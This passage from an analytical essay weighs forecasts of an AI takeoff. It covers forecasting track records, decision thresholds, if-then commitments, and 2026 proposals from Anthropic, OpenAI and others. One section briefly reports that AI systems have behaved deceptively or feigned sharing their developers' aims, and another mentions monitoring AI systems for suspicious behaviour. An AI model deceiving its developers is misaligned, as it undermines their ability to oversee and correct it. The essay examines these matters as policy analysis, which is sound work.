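The principle concerns the average change in a forecast, so it allows many small moves in one direction if there is a chance of a large move in the other. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance this year will probably lower that figure each month that it doesn't happen, and will raise it to 100% if it does. Likewise, a sound median forecast for AGI can move later with each year that passes without it. A median that keeps moving earlier is more informative, because only news can cause that.

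Across the field, forecast dates have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report this for surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power, and think agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are not very independent, because the people behind them had all seen ChatGPT's release.

Such a long run of moves in one direction suggests that people had reacted too slowly, particularly to GPT-3. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and calls AI an anomaly, where techniques that work in every other field fail. By his account, the top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the pattern were that dependable, forecasters could correct for it by raising their numbers, and a forecaster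 who knew about it and didn't would be breaking the rule.

Forecasters have not always underestimated progress or moved their dates earlier. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey got two of the five benchmarks for 2025 almost exactly right and guessed too high on another. Cotra overestimated progress that year and then, by her own account in Planned Obsolescence, underestimated it the next. Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, then moved it earlier again. Anyone who expected at the start of 2025 that dates would keep moving earlier would have been wrong about the direction for most of a year. Alexander himself notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

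Economists have turned the principle into a statistical test. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure how much a person's beliefs move by adding up the squared changes in *p*, the probability she assigns to an event, and measure her uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). If she updates correctly, her total movement equals, on average, the fall in her uncertainty.

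Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50%, twice. Her movement is 4 × 0.3², or 0.36, but she is as uncertain as when she began. A person who did this regularly would be reacting to noise. If she had gone straight from 50% to 100% because the event happened, her movement would have been 0.25 and her uncertainty would have fallen by the same amount.

Kokotajlo's revisions look less erratic on this measure than in the headlines. His median for AGI was 2030 in November 2020, 2028 in April 2025 and the end of 2030 in January 2026. He therefore gave AGI by the end of 2030 about a 50% chance in both 2020 and 2026. If that chance rose to 65% in between, which is a guess, his total movement was only 0.045. A shift of more than two years in the median can correspond to a modest change in probability. The test provides little evidence about one person, though, because it concerns averages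 over many forecasts.

The constant movement in Kokotajlo's forecasts shows how little five years of evidence had settled. By January 2026, he had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4, reasoning models and coding agents, and he was about as unsure about 2030 as before.

Corrections to the AI 2027 timeline model moved one version's median by more than two years, with no new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo later moved his own date partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. Neither change was unreasonable, but if a bug fix or a good impression can move a date that far, readers should treat the date as uncertain by at least that much, even if the model gives a narrower range.

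### The case that the record supports short timelines

The best argument for short timelines begins with the areas where AI has most exceeded expectations, which are mathematics, code and research skills. These matter more than laundry or driverless cars because a takeoff would come from AI doing research. Todd found that nearly every group had underestimated the pace of progress over the 18 months to October 2026, including people accused of falling for hype.

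He also says he was wrong to expect a wide gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and AI having new ideas. Expecting that gap is a common reason for long timelines. But AI went from doing well on FrontierMath to solving hundreds of open problems within about a year. In mathematics, at least, test scores turned out to be a good guide to original work, and sceptics who had discounted them were wrong on this point.

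Usefulness has not lagged in the way Patel's remark suggests, either. AI companies' revenue exceeded the forecasts of AI Digest's respondents, who, Epoch AI notes, probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else.

METR's finding that progress at one leading company has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is direct evidence of acceleration. The fast school predicted this kind of departure from the trend, and the slow school did not. Until 2026, every benchmark result could be read as the continuation of a trend rather than a sign of takeoff. Anyone who gave a takeoff this decade a probability of 1% or 2% should by now have raised it severalfold.

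### The case that it does not

The opposing case is that no forecast of takeoff has come true. Most of the forecasts that did come true extended an existing trend, or assumed slightly faster progress, which gives little support to a forecast of when progress will accelerate.

People have also mistaken progress on hard, well-defined problems for general intelligence before. Open Philanthropy (2016) recounts that some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. By one account, John McCarthy started his Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years. This optimism may have rested partly on the idea that a machine able to master chess would be most of the way to human-level AI. Computers did master chess, but that led to very little else. The comparison is imperfect because today's models are far more general than a chess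 program, but mathematics with checkable answers resembles chess more than other intellectual work does.

The forecasters who expected a takeoff soon have not been especially accurate about the steps towards it. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events had moved more slowly than AI 2027 projected. Company leaders have repeatedly missed the dates they gave. Forecasters who expected no large effect on jobs or growth by 2026 were right, and so were those who expected driverless cars to take much longer than promised.

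The bias that Lehmann measured also tilts the comparison in favour of the fast school, because the slow school's failed forecasts show up decades before its successful ones. By comparison, the absence of a takeoff so far is almost no evidence against the fast school. If the fast school gave a takeoff a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and the slow school gave it 1%, reaching that date without one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 0.91, which would lower the odds on the fast school by less than a tenth.

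A sceptic can reasonably wait for an acceleration at a second company, or another at Anthropic, before giving METR's finding much weight.

Advocates of short timelines seem to be on stronger ground about how fast AI is improving at research, but sceptics seem right that little can be inferred from that about a date. In the invented example, a reader who accepts the tournament's ratio of 2.8 and also treats METR's finding as four times as likely before a takeoff reaches 54%. A reader who thinks that test scores are no evidence about takeoff, and that a new training method explains the speed-up, stays at 16.5%. Two defensible judgements about likelihood ratios are enough to produce that gap. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

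## What record would justify acting on short timelines

People who put the chance of a takeoff at 16.5% and at 54% may still agree about what to do, because the right decision also depends on what an action costs. A simple rule from decision theory is to act when

probability × loss × share of the loss averted > cost

The probability is the chance of a takeoff by a given date. The loss is the expected harm if a takeoff happens and nobody has prepared, allowing for the chance that things go well anyway.

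Suppose an intelligence explosion would cause a loss of 1,000 units. An action that sacrifices 1 unit to avert 10% of that loss would prevent 100 units, so it is worthwhile if the probability of an explosion is above 1%. An action that sacrifices 100 units to avert 30% would prevent 300, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above about 33%. Erdil puts the probability of an explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. By their own estimates, both should take the first action, but only Kokotajlo should take the second.

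The record of accuracy needed depends on the action. If an action takes few resources, forecasters with short timelines need only a record good enough that dismissing them would be unreasonable. Their record has to be stronger to justify an action that takes many resources, because it must persuade people who now think a takeoff soon is unlikely.

Even an excellent record of forecasting dates would help estimate only one of the three numbers on the left of the rule. The loss and the share averted are guesses too, and nobody has a record of forecasting them. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how different policies would change the expected dates.

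The share of the loss that a programme averts also depends on when the takeoff comes. Sarma and colleagues note that expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. Suppose a programme costs 10 units and, once complete, would avert 10% of a loss of 1,000 units. It is worth funding if the probability of a takeoff is above 10%. But if the takeoff comes when the programme can avert only 1% of the loss, the programme breaks even only if a takeoff is certain. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for measures that work quickly and can weaken the case for slow ones.

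### Waiting for better evidence

The rule treats the choice as now or never, but people can often wait and see. Take the expensive action again, and someone who puts the probability at 40%. If she acts now, she gains 0.4 × 300 − 100 = 20 units on average. Suppose instead that another year of data will move her either to 60% or to 10%. For her present 40% to be sound, she must think there is a 60% chance of ending up at the higher figure. If she waits and acts only in that case, she gains

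0.6 × (0.6 × 300 − 100) = 48

Waiting is worth more than twice as much as acting now, because it saves her the cost whenever the news is reassuring.

This assumes that the action would work as well a year later. If the delay reduced the share averted from 30% to about 22%, the two choices would be equally good, and a larger reduction would make acting now better. The delay would be much more damaging if the takeoff might happen within the year. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have a better case for waiting than people who expect a fast one, even if they agree about when it will start.

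It also matters whether she can change her mind. If she could start now and cancel after a year with only 20 of the 100 units spent, she would gain 40 on average and would not risk starting too late. An irreversible action needs stronger evidence than one that takes the same resources but can be cancelled. The harm may also be irreversible, which is already a reason to set the loss high.

### What a strong record would look like

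A record strong enough to justify expensive actions would include many resolved questions, with the questions and the rules for resolving them set in advance. Forecasters with short and long timelines would have answered the same questions, and those with short timelines would have done better than both the other group and simple rules such as "continue the trend". Some of the questions would also have been about acceleration itself.

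It takes a lot of questions to identify skill. Suppose you think it equally likely that a forecaster is right 70% of the time and that she is flipping a coin. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that she has skill by 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. If she really is right 70% of the time, each forecast adds on average

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

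to the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so she needs about 36 independent forecasts. That is only an average, and she would need about 95 to have a 90% chance of getting there.

Doing better than a coin flip is also a weak test. It takes about 140 forecasts to distinguish the forecaster from a rival who is right 60% of the time, and that comparison is closer to the dispute between forecasters with short and long timelines.

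AI forecasts are not independent either. Suppose they come in groups of five, such as five benchmarks in the same year, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. Five forecasts are then worth 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent ones, so it would take 108 forecasts to match the 36 independent ones. At one group a year, that would take about 22 years. If every pair of forecasts in the record had a correlation of 0.3, no number of them would be worth more than about 3.3 independent ones.

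Asking more questions about the same year's models is therefore of little use. Frequent rounds of questions on different subjects would help more, and Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away.

The table compares some of the existing records with this standard.

| Record | Resolved so far | Rivals on the same questions | Beat a simple rule | Questions about acceleration |
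|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey of researchers | 32 milestones, scored in 2023 | No | Barely | No |
| 2022 tournament | 38 questions, four on AI capabilities | Yes | Level with "continue the trend" | No |
| AI Digest's survey for 2025 | Five benchmarks and a few other questions | Yes, about equally accurate | Not tested | No |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad | One shared question | Yes | Not tested | Only indirectly |
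| AI 2027 | 15 numerical predictions | No | Not tested | Yes, mostly not yet due |

None of these comes close, and the acceleration column has the fewest entries. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, the few numerical forecasts of acceleration were too low, even though they came from people who expected it. But this is one event at one company, and its cause is still disputed.

How much the gap matters depends on the probability a person starts with. Someone who starts at 20% passes 33% after seeing evidence that is twice as likely to appear when a takeoff is coming as when one isn't. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence that is about 50 times as likely, and nothing in the record so far is that strong.

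### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore forecasts of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory, so they rely on judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

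They also argue that a good track record can't settle who is right about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the exact chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet showing that the other was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

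The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough with the log score. Rivals should therefore face the same questions, although 100,000 is still far more than anyone will ever collect.

But this argument concerns tiny probabilities, whereas the disagreement about takeoff by a given date is between figures like 20% and 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future skill, but they complain that forecasters choose milestones that are too easy. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, because the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams, and they thought it meant little for policy.

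Their main argument therefore counts more against estimates of the loss than against estimates of the date. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a minuscule chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe today's AI, not the systems people worry about.

The most common reply is that doing nothing also relies on a forecast. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that they call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase" the risk, which is a confident prediction about an uncertain subject. Anyone who decides not to prepare for a takeoff is assuming that it is unlikely or distant. People who made that assumption have forecast no better than those who feared a takeoff, and much worse on mathematics.

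Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. This is a strong argument against banning open models on a hunch. It is much weaker against paying for outside evaluators or asking companies to publish figures, because these measures restrict hardly anyone.

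*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is consistently accurate. The usual alternative is a word such as "serious", which requires just as much judgement but can't be scored. Numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then head of America's competition regulator, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%.

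Forecasters can build a record before the most important stage of a takeoff by predicting earlier stages, some of which will happen at several companies. For example, they can predict when AI will double the pace of progress at a second company, or triple it at the first. This answers some people's objection that nobody can have a record of forecasting an event that has never happened. However, the record would not test whether the acceleration can sustain itself once people are no longer doing the research. The existing evidence is also discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

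False alarms are a more practical worry. Anyone who follows the rule and acts at a probability just over 1% should expect the action to prove unnecessary about 99 times in 100. Acting is still reasonable if the measure is modest, but the public may see it as a mistake. Suppose each false alarm does 20 units of damage by making people less willing to heed the next warning. The threshold for a modest measure then rises from 1% to 17.5%, because 100*p* has to exceed 1 + 20(1 − *p*). Advocates can avoid much of this damage by defending modest measures without promising that anything will happen by 2027.

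Sarma and colleagues list other harms of acting too early. Regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hamper open-source developers and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also warn that talk of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. The rule has this weakness, because raising the assumed loss from 1,000 units to 100,000 justifies the expensive action at any probability above 0.33%. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, the share of the loss averted is negative, and a larger loss strengthens the case against restricting AI.

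### Acting on triggers instead of dates

Some policies don't depend on forecasting dates because they take effect when something observable happens. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes promises to put particular protections in place if an AI model gains a particular ability. For example, a company might promise much tighter security for any model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The standard form includes a promise to delay deployment if necessary. The aim is to be ready without slowing AI down before there is a reason to.

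Conditional commitments are attractive because people who disagree about timelines can sign the same one. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 loses little by agreeing to a condition she thinks won't apply for decades. The news site Transformer reported that prominent advocates of "evidence-based" AI policy had arrived at nearly the same idea, an advance plan that matches possible developments to responses.

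Triggers have a poor record so far. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes promises someone might have made in 2020, such as to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI systems have since done these things or come close, and nobody has paused. Although companies broke no promises, since hardly anyone made them in 2020, this suggests that a condition that sounds alarming in advance can seem ordinary by the time it is met. Sarma and colleagues are sceptical of automatic "trip wires" for the same reason. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single such result changed policy much.

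They prefer triggers that make people reconsider their assumptions, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own figure had reached 26% by August 2026, so that trigger may not be far off, though the two measures differ slightly.

Triggers also work badly when AI improves quickly. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months and a response takes six months to organise, the horizon will be 2.8 times the trigger level when the response begins. Setting the trigger lower leaves time to respond, but choosing the level requires predicting how quickly AI will get from there to the dangerous level, which is the kind of forecast the trigger was supposed to replace.

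*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and further acceleration likely if the trend continues. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document dated the previous day, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

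Anthropic had good reason not to wait for observations. In October it had warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Benchmark results come out after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late.

But outsiders cannot score the forecast that replaced the observations. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not specified which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Anthropic could give METR dated probabilities now and let it publish them once they no longer help competitors. That would start the kind of record the debate most lacks, with almost no downside.

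The measures that follow from the threshold are fairly undemanding compared with stopping. Anthropic plans to record critical work on AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". By the decision rule, an unpublished forecast may well be an adequate basis for the measures Anthropic is taking, but it would be a poor basis for asking everyone else to accept the stricter ones.

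### The proposals of late 2026

Lifland and colleagues made the most demanding proposal alongside their November forecast. They want the whole industry to pause or greatly slow frontier development, and they want governments to then reach an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher trustworthy, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. If such a system will probably arrive in 2027, as they forecast, a pause easily passes the 33% test. For readers who don't share that forecast, the only support for a pause is the record on acceleration, which is thin.

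A pause by one company is much harder to justify, because its rivals would carry on. If such a pause averted 5% of the loss and cost 60 units, it would not be worth doing even if a takeoff were certain. This is one reason companies make their promises depend on each other. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share filing that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but slow down only with the rest of the industry.

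On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a position between a pause and business as usual. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining the steps partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training.

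This trigger requires no agreement on dates, but it needs a measure that tracks the danger. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could do more of that training while staying under the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures. That seems right, and a limit based on several measures would also be harder to game.

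In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and accidents as well as try to prevent them. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without escaping human control. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) makes a related case for critical infrastructure and argues that American operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

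The case for resilience depends less on forecasts because resilience is useful even without a takeoff. Suppose that making hospitals and power grids more robust costs 10 units and averts 2% of the loss from a takeoff. If that is the only benefit, the spending is worthwhile only if the probability of a takeoff is at least 50%. If it also saves 8 units by preventing ordinary failures and attacks, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it saves 10, the spending is justified at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in 2024 that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who criticised their essay added that such policies should also help if the risk is high, and averting 2% of a very large loss is not much protection.

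Better measurement takes even fewer resources, and it supplies the evidence for everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. So far, the two sides have rarely answered the same questions about acceleration. They would do so if each forecast the other's next results.

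The table applies the rule to five actions, again with a loss of 1,000 units. The costs and shares are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. With these figures, someone who puts the probability at 16.5% should support the first three actions, and someone who puts it at 54% should support all five.

| Action | Cost | Share of loss averted | Probability needed | Evidence that would supply it |
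|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published measurements and outside evaluators | 1 | 10% | 1% | The existing record is enough |
| More robust hospitals, power grids and banks | 10, less 8 in ordinary benefits | 2% | 10% | Mostly the ordinary failures and attacks these measures would prevent |
| Stricter security and monitoring at AI companies | 15 | 10% | 15% | An outside measurement of AI speeding up research, such as METR's |
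| Shared limits on capability | 40 | 20% | 20% | The same acceleration at a second company, and measures shown to track ability |
| International pause | 100 | 30% | 33% | Continued acceleration that forecasters with short timelines predicted in advance and their rivals did not |
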